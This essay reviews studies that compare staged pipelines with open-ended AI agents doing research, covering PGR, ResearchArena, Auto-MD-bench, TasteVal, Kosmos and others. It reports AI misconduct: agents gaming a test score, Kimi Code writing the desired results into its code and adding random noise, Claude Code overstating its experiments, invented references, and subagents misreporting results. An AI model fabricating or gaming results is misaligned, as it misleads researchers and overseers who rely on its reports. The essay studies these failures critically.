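PGR = (A_method − A_weak) / (A_ceiling − A_weak).

Here A_weak is the teacher's accuracy, A_method is the strong model's accuracy after training with the teacher's help, and A_ceiling is its accuracy after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

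Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 70% accuracy recovers half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0.23 would correspond to 64.6% accuracy, and a PGR of 0.97 to 79.4%.

### Nine agents and two people

Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the task in parallel, each in an isolated sandbox that contained no correct labels for the training or test data. They could send predictions to a remote scoring program, post findings to a shared forum and exchange code. Within five days they reached a PGR of 0.97, using 800 agent-hours in total. Computing and model calls cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

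The gap is large, but the people tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. At eight hours a day, two people would have worked 112 hours in a week, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose among methods. The score of 0.97 therefore probably overstates how well the winning method would do on fresh data, even leaving aside the entries that gamed the score.

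Trying the methods on other problems is a fairer test. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to judging whether answers to mathematics and coding questions were correct, allowing changes only to the settings. The top-scoring method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied heavily on the untrained strong model's guesses, which were much worse for code.

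They also tried one method at production scale. For each pair of replies, this method asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, estimates how reliable the teacher is on pairs of that kind, and combines the two with Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher picks B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better, the probability of A becomes

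(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61.

The method still leans towards A, but less confidently, and the strong model trains on these revised probabilities.

This method reached a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat task. When the team applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's own preferences on the new data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, since they only asked the model for an immediate choice between A and B. One null result doesn't show that the other methods would fail, but nothing the agents found has yet proved useful at that scale.

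### A fixed workflow hurt, but a starting direction helped

The nine agents had no prescribed workflow. In earlier development runs, Wen and colleagues had required agents to propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick test, train in full, analyse the results and repeat. Agents did worse with this workflow than with none, which the team attributes to the workflow pushing untested ideas into full training. This is the study's most relevant finding for the choice between staged pipelines and open-ended agents, because the same kind of agent worked on the same problem with and without fixed steps.

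This evidence is also weak. Wen and colleagues saw the pattern across many development runs but did not validate it at full scale, and they published no scores for the comparison. Developers usually keep changing prompts and tools during development, so the runs may have differed in other ways. They also tested only one workflow, and a better one might have done less harm.

Wen and colleagues found that a different kind of structure helped, which was giving each agent its own vague starting direction. They compared a team of nine agents that had no suggested direction with a team whose agents each had one. The team with directions improved much faster and finished with a higher PGR. Without directions, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

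To measure the crowding, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. Nine agents in nine different families give an entropy of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If six are working on self-training and three on one other family, it falls to 0.92, and if all nine choose the same family, it is zero. Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions and stayed higher in the other.

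Agents made much slower progress with a large pool of detailed research ideas, which Claude generated in advance, than with vague directions. The pool was skewed toward a few approaches, and many ideas that sounded principled did not work. An agent following a vague direction could drop a poor idea after the first bad result, whereas committing to the pool wasted computing time.

Assigning the agents different directions helped them, but dictating their next step hurt their results. Nine copies of one model share the same tendencies, and nothing in a free-running loop makes them diverge. A staged pipeline could assign directions just as easily, so the benefit of doing so is not an argument against stages. It does show that "less structure is better" is too simple a reading of Anthropic's experiment.

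### ResearchArena and FARS

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared lightly guided coding agents with a more elaborate pipeline at producing whole papers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* Their scaffold, ResearchArena, gives an agent a field of computer science, such as compiler optimisation or computer vision, and prompts it to produce a paper. They tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code, Moonshot AI's coding agent, with K2.5. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields, for a total of 117 papers.

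The pipeline was FARS (Fully Automated Research System), a closed system from Analemma in which several agents divide the work. Zhang and colleagues submitted 102 FARS papers and their own 117 papers to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that scores manuscripts from 0 to 10 without seeing the code or data.

The average scores were 5.45 for Claude Code's papers, 5.06 for FARS's, 4.93 for Codex's and 4.24 for Kimi Code's. ResearchArena's papers cost about $9 each, while FARS's cost about $1,040 each, for a reported total of $104,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a minimal scaffold around an off-the-shelf agent can match or surpass a heavily engineered system.

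The lead of 0.39 points is unlikely to be chance, since it is roughly three times the standard error of the difference, which is about 0.13 given the spread of scores. But only one of the three agents beat FARS, and the 117 papers together averaged 4.87, below the FARS average. If Zhang and colleagues had tested only Codex and Kimi Code, the same scaffold would have looked worse than the pipeline. The result depends at least as much on the model and coding agent as on the light guidance. The price gap is more robust because all three agents were far cheaper than FARS, though the two totals may not cover the same expenses.

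ResearchArena is not a clear case of an open-ended agent either, because it keeps separate stages for ideation, experiments, writing and review. The agent may revise its work at each of the first three stages, and a short guideline specifies what it must deliver. The agent chooses its own topic, method and experiments, but it must write a plan before it begins, and the guideline includes the instruction to "Execute every step in order". Wen and colleagues had criticized a very similar rule in their fixed workflow. The comparison with FARS is therefore between a pipeline with less structure and one with more.

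### What the code and logs revealed

The manuscript-only reviewer was also poor at distinguishing accepted papers from rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues gave it 100 of each from ICLR 2025, and the accepted papers scored only 0.25 points higher on average, compared with a gap of 1.52 points in human reviewers' scores. Claude Code's papers averaged slightly higher than a typical human submission (5.45 against 5.42), but because the reviewer separated good papers from bad ones so weakly, this is weak evidence of their quality.

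Zhang and colleagues added artifact-aware review, in which each of the three agents reviewed all 117 papers with read-only access to the code, logs and results, and looked up the references online. Two of the researchers then inspected every paper and its files by hand.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
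| Paper does not match its own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Invented or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small to support a conclusion | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan or paper | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. One of Claude Code's papers claimed to have tested 87 benchmark programs when the files supported only 20. Kimi Code's failures were worse. For one paper, it wrote the desired results into the program and generated the reported measurements by adding random variation to them. The guideline given to every agent required each number to match the saved results, but that instruction alone did not prevent these failures.

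Codex reported its work most honestly, partly because it attempted less. It planned about six experiments per paper, compared with 13 for Kimi Code, and often presented its work as a pilot study. One Codex paper tested its idea with only one model on one dataset of small images, so it may establish very little even if it is accurate.

None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference. The best averaged 6 on the reviewers' scale, where 8 meant acceptance. When Codex repeated its work in eight of the fields on much faster hardware, its average score fell from 4.50 to 4.26. Zhang and colleagues conclude that experimental design was the limiting factor.

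Nobody reviewed the FARS papers in this way, so we don't know whether they contain more or fewer fabrications than Claude Code's. FARS may have lost because its papers were presented less well, even if they were more accurate. That would matter for this comparison because many pipeline stages exist to catch these errors.

### What The Agentic Scientist's experiments tested

Lange and colleagues at Sakana ran a larger set of comparisons inside a single pipeline, The Agentic Scientist. They gave it five machine-learning tasks, including predicting the next frames of the video game Pong and designing better methods for tuning settings. They ran each task with 14 combinations of model and coding agent, for 70 runs in total. Each run ended in a paper after 20 rounds of ideas, and the automated reviewer from the earlier AI Scientist work scored the paper.

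Newer models generally scored higher, while the choice of coding agent made little difference with the same model. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, ranked lowest with GPT-5.6 Sol but highest with Claude Opus 5. Model developers' coding agents had no consistent advantage with their own models.

This is good evidence that one general-purpose coding agent can replace another. It doesn't show that scaffolds in general matter little, because all 70 runs used the same stages, rubrics and final audit. The scores also come from a reviewer that reads only the paper. Across the runs, they correlated with measured task performance at r = 0.44, so performance accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores (r² ≈ 0.19).

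Lange and colleagues nevertheless argue that reliable autonomy depends on both the model and the orchestration, the software that coordinates the agents. They support this with several ablations. In the main ones, the system tried to improve a program that trains a small language model in mathematics, while the researchers varied the number of parallel workers and the information those workers shared.

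Two workers roughly matched one worker's best accuracy in less than half the time, but four brought no further improvement. When the researchers stopped two workers from seeing each other's results, the search slowed and the gap between the workers widened. However, the final scores did not differ significantly, and each version ran only three times. These results show that shared memory can save time, but they do not establish the broader claim about reliability.

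The ablation most relevant to reliability comes from the project on Error Diffusion, a method of training networks without backpropagation. Lange and colleagues varied the rubric that defined a valid implementation. When the rubric did not explicitly prohibit backpropagation, the system reached 96.9% accuracy on handwritten digits but failed to implement Error Diffusion, so the result was useless for the study. With an explicit prohibition, it implemented the method correctly and reached 97.6%. With a stricter rubric that included detailed rules about how the error signal could travel, it reached 97.1%, and its search narrowed to one type of solution.

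The rubric clearly mattered, but an open-ended agent could use it too. None of these ablations tests the model with the same task and rules but without the pipeline, so they do not measure how much the fixed sequence of stages contributes. They do suggest that much of the benefit of good orchestration comes from defining success clearly.

### Comparisons with the same model

Two other studies each used the same model for all their systems and varied how the systems chose their next step. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) set 15 medical prediction tasks, such as estimating from hospital records whether a patient will die in intensive care. All the systems used the model Qwen3.8 Flash and ran on identical machines. Each had three attempts at every task, with 12 hours per attempt and no internet access.

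Codex worked freely, and Autoresearch was the same coding agent following Karpathy's written loop. The other two systems used tree search. AIDE, a system for machine-learning engineering, always extended its best program so far, while AI Scientist v2 followed the four experimental stages described earlier.

Zhou and colleagues converted each raw score m to a common scale:

s = (m − m₀) / (1 − m₀),

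where m₀ is the score of uninformative predictions and any negative result counts as zero. For example, many of the tasks use a measure on which guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking of patients earns 1. A raw score of 0.76 on that measure becomes 0.52.

| System | Average score | Average score without invalid runs | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.086 |
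| Autoresearch | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.075 |
| AIDE | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.128 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.355 | 0.467 | 0.072 |
| Simple standard models | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.027 |

The two systems built on Codex did best, and the written loop made almost no difference to the score. AI Scientist v2 came last, mainly because 12 of its 45 submissions were invalid. Even excluding the invalid submissions, it scored below the simple standard models, which Zhou and colleagues trained with fixed settings and no agent.

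The fixed stages may not be the cause of AI Scientist v2's weaker results. Codex averaged the predictions of several trained models, a reliable way to improve accuracy, in 89% of its valid runs, while AI Scientist v2 did so in 31%. The stages could have discouraged this, or the system's prompts may never have suggested it. Zhou and colleagues also had to adapt AI Scientist v2, which was built to write papers. They switched off its writing and review and divided the 12 hours among its stages, so some of the time went to ablations, which help to explain a result but may do little to improve a prediction. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) makes the general point that research frameworks build in so much structure that their contribution is hard to separate from the underlying agent's ability.

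*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng et al., 2026) compared a self-directed agent with three systems that use a fixed evolutionary loop like AlphaEvolve's. The CORAL agent decides which earlier programs to study and when to test a new one, and it keeps its own notes. All four systems ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same starting and scoring programs.

A single CORAL agent achieved the best average score on all 11 tasks in mathematics and computer systems, and beat the best previously known result on eight. It typically needed 5 to 20 scored attempts, while the fixed loops needed 60 to 100. On a separate problem, it cut a program's running time from 147,734 processor cycles to 1,350 in 56 scored attempts. OpenEvolve, an open-source system in the style of AlphaEvolve, reached 2,740 cycles in 363 attempts.

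This is the strongest result in favour of letting the agent choose, but the count of attempts favours CORAL because it excludes tests the agent can run privately before submitting code. Running time is a fairer basis for comparison, since Qu and colleagues stopped CORAL after the shortest time that any of its rivals had taken. CORAL's scaffold also imposes some structure, periodically reminding the agent to record what it has learned and prompting it to change direction when progress stalls. Like Anthropic's assigned directions, these prompts counter an agent's tendency to keep refining one idea.

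### How model, budget and grader distort the comparisons

The studies differ on how much the model matters. In Lange and colleagues' sweep, newer models wrote papers that scored higher, but when Zhou and colleagues ran Codex with three different models, the average scores ranged only from 0.517 to 0.520. Lange and colleagues used reviewer scores, which can rise with better ideas and better prose, while Zhou and colleagues scored predictions from patient records, which may have a ceiling that all three models had nearly reached.

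On other tasks, both the model and the scaffold matter. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) measures whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings. In the OpenHands scaffold, replacing o4-mini with GPT-5 raised the score from 31.9 to 37.9. Another scaffold, Codex, scored 41.9 with GPT-5 at a medium setting. Switching scaffolds therefore raised the score about two-thirds as much as switching models, although the GPT-5 settings may have differed. A comparison such as Claude Code against FARS cannot separate the two effects, because both the model and the scaffold change and one model is unnamed.

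Budgets are hard to match across systems. In *FIRE-Bench*, OpenHands with GPT-5 cost $10.74, while Codex cost $2.21 and scored higher. In ResearchArena, Claude Code spent an average of 13 hours on a paper and Kimi Code about four. Systems given equal time may still spend different amounts, because one may make many more model calls per hour. An agent may also plan differently if it knows its limit. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes an experiment that keeps a coding agent's spending cap the same and varies only whether the agent is told about it.

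The choice of grader can change which system wins. When Claude Code and Kimi Code reviewed the ResearchArena papers, both gave Claude Code's papers the highest average, but Codex rated its own highest by a full point. The reviewers also differed in severity. Their average scores ranged from 2.9 for Codex to 5.7 for Kimi Code, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst sets of papers.

An automatic score avoids this kind of favouritism but measures only what its designers chose. In the medical tasks, AI Scientist v2 had the lowest calibration error of the four systems, meaning that its predicted risks came closest to the rates at which patients died or fell ill, but the main score did not include calibration. A design can also look worse on a measure simply because the task did not ask for that quality. When Zhou and colleagues added calibration to the stated goal of one task, the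 average calibration error across all four systems fell from 0.172 to 0.016, with no loss in the original score.

### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) is a useful model for reporting such a test. Its comparison of Claude Code and Codex records the agent and model versions, uses identical hardware, and fixes the data and scoring program before any run begins. It sets both agents to "high" reasoning effort without assuming that the two companies define "high" the same way.

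A test of staged pipelines against open-ended agents could avoid that last problem by using the same model for every run. In one group of runs, code would enforce a sequence of stages. A second group would receive the same sequence as written advice, and a third would receive only the goal. All three would have the same tools, starting programs, background reading and rules about what counts as a valid method. The Codex and Autoresearch runs in *Auto-MD-bench* come close to the second and third groups, but no study covered here has added a matching group with enforced stages.

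The researchers would have to limit time and spending, and put equal effort into writing the prompts for each group. They would decide beforehand how to count crashed runs, since excluding them changed AI Scientist v2's result from 0.355 to 0.467. No one would be allowed to pick the best outputs, and the final score would come from data that no run had used for feedback. Graders evaluating papers would need the code and logs, with anything that identifies the system removed.

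The test would also need many different problems, because a sequence that suits routine model training may be useless for an unsolved problem. It would need more than one generation of model too. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* cites Agentless, a 2024 software-repair system that always located the fault, wrote a repair and then checked it. This fixed pipeline fixed more problems than the open-ended agents it was compared with, at $0.70 each. The results from *CORAL* and *Auto-MD-bench* favor open-ended agents, but they involve newer models and different tasks. Running the same pipeline and the same agent with both old and new models would show whether better models have reduced the value of fixed stages.

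## Expert grading of agents given an open research question

Most of the controlled comparisons used tasks that are scored automatically. On an open research question, an agent has to choose the data, decide what evidence would settle the question, and notice when an approach has failed. Experts have to grade the result, and they need days to judge a single project properly, so studies that rely on expert grading are small.

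### The shadow evaluation

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a research paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot find the answer online or recall it from training. The authors have spent months on the same question, so they know it far better than most conference reviewers would.

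The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show. Fine-tuning a model to write more formally changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and scaling that change up or down can adjust how formally it writes. The agent had to find out whether such changes can break a persona into separate traits and control them.

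The other paper, led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tabular data, such as patient records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it received. The agent had to design an alarm that detects harmful changes in the data and ignores harmless ones, such as a rescaled column. It also had to explain why the alarm suited this kind of model better than others.

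Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had a virtual machine, web access, $3,000 for model calls and separate GPU credits. They could create subagents and check their remaining time and money at any time. The agents originally had five days, but Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth after the agents submitted drafts that their own reviewing subagents had rated as weak rejects. The researchers also patched a bug in OpenClaw and asked for more readable rewrites, but gave no scientific advice.

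The expert graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personas paper a 2, and Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper a 1. Africa objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked its five main traits, which included formal, cheerful and verbose. The agent also measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list for that trait. A model trained on formal text will use more words from a list of formal words, so this test was partly circular. According to the paper itself, changing the weights worked no better than an existing method once the two had equal capacity.

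The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent then proposed an alarm that used only the model's outputs, but Nguyen considered this alarm a copy of earlier methods. On a measure where random guessing scores 0.5, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and only 0.60 on real ones.

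Both authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and found the early hypotheses similar to their own first attempts. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, for example, the TabPFN agent traced the problem to a missing directory. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had misrepresented its results, whereas many of the ResearchArena papers whose code and logs reviewers inspected had done so. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught every case.

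### Five recurring failures

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University about the study, reports that the research team spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs. The team found the same five failures in both runs.

The agents had poor judgement about what a publishable study requires. They relied on small datasets that they had written or altered, and they misjudged the quality of their drafts. Their own reviewing subagents never recommended acceptance, but the more lenient Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

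The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. The AI reviews raised many of the problems that Africa and Nguyen later identified, including the hand-picked traits, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Africa noticed during the run that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

Neither agent abandoned a failing project and started again. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within the first fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left, but it used them to produce a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had failed to build was impossible.

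The agents also managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from records of human work.

Finally, the agents gradually stopped following instructions. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

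### Was the scaffold to blame?

One expert thought that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter harness would prevent some of these failures, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of *Nature*'s news report on the study.

The agents also stopped exploring early, which supports this view. The scaffold barred them from writing the paper during the first 48 hours, but a subagent could lift the restriction if it judged the exploration sufficient. A staged pipeline could have enforced the full 48 hours, and a few lines of code could have rejected a ten-page paper. It is harder to think of a rule that would have led the agents to better data or a better idea.

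OpenClaw also had a fault that crashed sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models. The researchers' patch reset the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. The memory loss may have contributed to the forgotten instructions, but the personas run failed in much the same way with far fewer resets.

To test the objection, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its developer's own scaffold. If the agent stopped early, an outer loop restarted it with a new review of its paper. This solved the problem of unspent money, but the agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It did find a dataset with real changes, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution.

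This makes it unlikely that OpenClaw's faults explain everything. However, the team put less work into the second scaffold than the first, and neither was a specialised research system. After two pilot runs, the team had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold, but the model made broad changes based on a single example and fixed none of the main problems.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced how they designed the test and read the logs. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not just report failure, which may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to present its failure as a finding.

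Experts also differ in their opinions. Anthropic collected experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals, and estimates that other researchers would agree with them 77% of the time. However, scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are so low that a different grader would probably have rejected the papers too.

The small sample is a more serious problem. Before the runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that the authors would accept an agent's paper, and their median estimate was 30%. If that were the true rate for each paper, both papers would still be rejected 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The study describes in detail how two projects failed, but two are too few to estimate how often such projects fail.

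### Newer agents on open questions

Kirgis and colleagues plan further rounds with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Two studies from October 2026 report related tests of other frontier agents.

In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) worked with scientists at US national laboratories. Each scientist supplied an unpublished idea for a follow-up to one of their own papers and a list of conditions that a good follow-up must meet. The subjects included plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions, though such a strict standard can hide partial successes. An integrity check also failed 114 of the papers, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The agents in the shadow evaluation did better in this respect, perhaps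 because the main agent was told to check its subagents.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique as effective as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The test has used only one target technique so far, but performance was easy to measure, so the lack of a clear score cannot be the only reason agents struggle with open research.

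### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reached a much more favourable result in *TasteVal*. They define research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it measures only the last two.

It has eight tasks from AI development, on subjects such as preparing training data and predicting human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models cannot train on them, but they published a similar one they did not use. In that task, the agent is given about five billion tokens, or word fragments, of raw web text in nine languages and must choose the best 500 million for training a small language model.

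The model being tested acts as the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. Monitoring models check that the Coder adds no research ideas of its own. The Researcher sees a score on validation data after each submission, while hidden test data determine the final result. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one GPU or 120 hours of elapsed time.

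Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets as the models but no AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline, which is a demanding standard because the models' results are averages over six runs.

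To compare a model with the baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores, s, and calculate

compute multiplier = (GPU hours the expert needed to reach s) / (GPU hours the model needed to reach s).

The side with the lower final score counts as having used its whole budget, which is 40 hours in these examples. If the expert finishes with a lower score than the model, and the model passed the expert's final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. If the model finishes lower, and the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 / 40 = 0.25.

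A model's overall figure is the geometric mean of its multipliers, taken first across the runs of each task and then across tasks. A model that is four times as fast on one task and four times as slow on another therefore averages 1. The expert baseline is a poor measure of models that surpass it, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and then converted the results into expert units.

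Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half the experts' computing time to reach the same score. It refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier barely changes when everyone is compared on the other seven. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results vary enormously between tasks. Opus 5.5's advantage was mostly speed, since its final improvement over a simple starting solution was only 1.14 times the experts'. Each of its runs cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

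Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether it helps to have one agent design the experiments and another run them. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 as the Researcher and 0.80 when it did everything itself. That difference is well within the noise, so the split brought no measurable gain in efficiency for this model. Working alone cost about half as much.

### How both findings can hold

Opus 4.8, the model used for both rejected papers, came close to the best human experts on TasteVal, so the contrast between the two studies is not due to newer models. The tasks, however, differ in several ways.

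| | Shadow evaluation | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | An open question and some background | A problem with data, rules and a scoring method |
| Feedback during the run | AI reviews of the draft paper | A score for each submission |
| What the agent must decide | What to study, which data to use and what would count as an answer | Which experiment to run next |
| What counts as success | A paper that its expert readers would accept | A high score for little computing time |

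On TasteVal, a poor idea soon gets a poor score, so the Researcher can drop it. The agents in the shadow evaluation had to work out for themselves whether an idea was poor or they had tested it badly, and they often got this wrong.

Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four of their tasks. The Researcher knew that a hidden score existed, but not how TasteVal calculated it, and had no validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the score, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people working under the same conditions. Still, the result fits the idea that a visible score accounts for much of the models' success.

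The studies also require different amounts of originality. A paper for a leading conference normally has to contribute something new, but a submission can evidently score well on TasteVal without doing so. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 classify 540 of the models' final submissions by searching for earlier work. It found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most of the more successful ones combined or adapted known techniques. The experts' submissions had no new components either.

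Both studies found a weakness in how agents account for chance variation. The strongest experts on TasteVal first measured how much a result varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Skipping these repeats may do little harm when a scoring program provides the final answer, but it is dangerous when the agent has to decide whether a hypothesis is false.

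Evidence from another field also suggests that research skills can develop unevenly. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### Kosmos and its shared record

The agents in the shadow evaluation lost track of their instructions within days. Edison Scientific, a company with close links to FutureHouse, designed Kosmos to keep a long investigation coherent by storing its findings outside any single agent. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works.

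A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective. Kosmos then works in cycles of up to ten tasks, using one kind of agent to analyse data by writing code and another to read scientific papers. After each cycle, it adds summaries of the agents' findings to a shared record, which Mitchener and colleagues call a world model, and uses it to choose the next tasks. When Kosmos judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

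Kosmos combines staged and open-ended design. People set its cycle and its two kinds of agent, but it chooses the tasks and can follow several lines of investigation at once. A run lasts up to 12 hours and on average involves about 200 agent runs, 1,500 papers and 42,000 lines of code. Scientists cannot redirect it during a run.

To measure accuracy, the team asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports against their own analyses or the literature. The scientists did not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited.

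| Type of statement | Share judged accurate | Number implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Interpretation was the weakest category, but only 19 of its statements were graded, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The low accuracy matters because a discovery usually depends on interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues attribute many of the errors to a tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important. A typical discovery in a report rests on about 25 claims, so at the overall error rate about five of them would be wrong. Experts still have to check each claim, though the links make this easier.

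Research groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that a full run did the equivalent of about six months of their own work. The Kosmos team calculated about four months, assuming 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis. Both figures measure the effort saved, not how much of that effort a good scientist would have thought worthwhile.

Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries by Kosmos. Three reproduced human researchers' earlier results on brain cooling in mice, the effect of humidity on solar-cell production, and the wiring of neurons in several species. The neuron study was already online and may have been in the models' training data, but Kosmos reached the main results again with older models that could not have been trained on it.

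The other four are claims of new contributions. Kosmos found genetic evidence that a protein called SOD2 may protect the heart from scarring, and it proposed how a DNA variant might lower the risk of type 2 diabetes. It also devised a way to estimate when particular changes occur during Alzheimer's disease. The collaborating scientists had also identified SOD2 in their own analysis, using the same general method, which supports the finding but makes it less clearly Kosmos's discovery. Kosmos's explanation of how cells regulate SOD2 relied on a binding site that is not in the standard databases.

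The most original claim concerns ageing neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Kosmos found that these cells in mice gradually lose flippases, enzymes that keep a certain fat molecule on the inside of the cell membrane. It proposed that the molecule then appears on the outside, where it signals immune cells to consume the neuron. The scientists who had collected the data had not noticed this pattern. They found it again in a second mouse dataset, though the changes were smaller, and saw a similar trend in human brain tissue. Those checks support the loss of flippases but do not establish that it causes immune cells to remove the neurons. When the Kosmos paper appeared in November 2025, laboratory tests of the SOD2 hypothesis were under way, and the evidence for all four new claims still came from analysing data.

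## What pushes developers toward more autonomy

Agents given open research questions still choose weak data and stick with failing approaches, yet developers keep giving them longer jobs with fewer fixed steps. Several pressures help explain this. Human attention is scarce, better models need less scaffolding, training on long tasks rewards models that manage their own work, and companies are competing to automate research. The evidence is much stronger for some of these pressures than for others.

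### Human attention is the slow step

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up of a process when only part of it gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s),

where p is the share of the original time that the faster part took and s is how many times faster it has become. Suppose AI does its share of a research project 100 times as fast as people did. If that share was 80% of the work, the project takes 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of the original time, a speed-up of 4.8. If it was 95%, the project takes 0.0595 of the original time, a speed-up of about 17.

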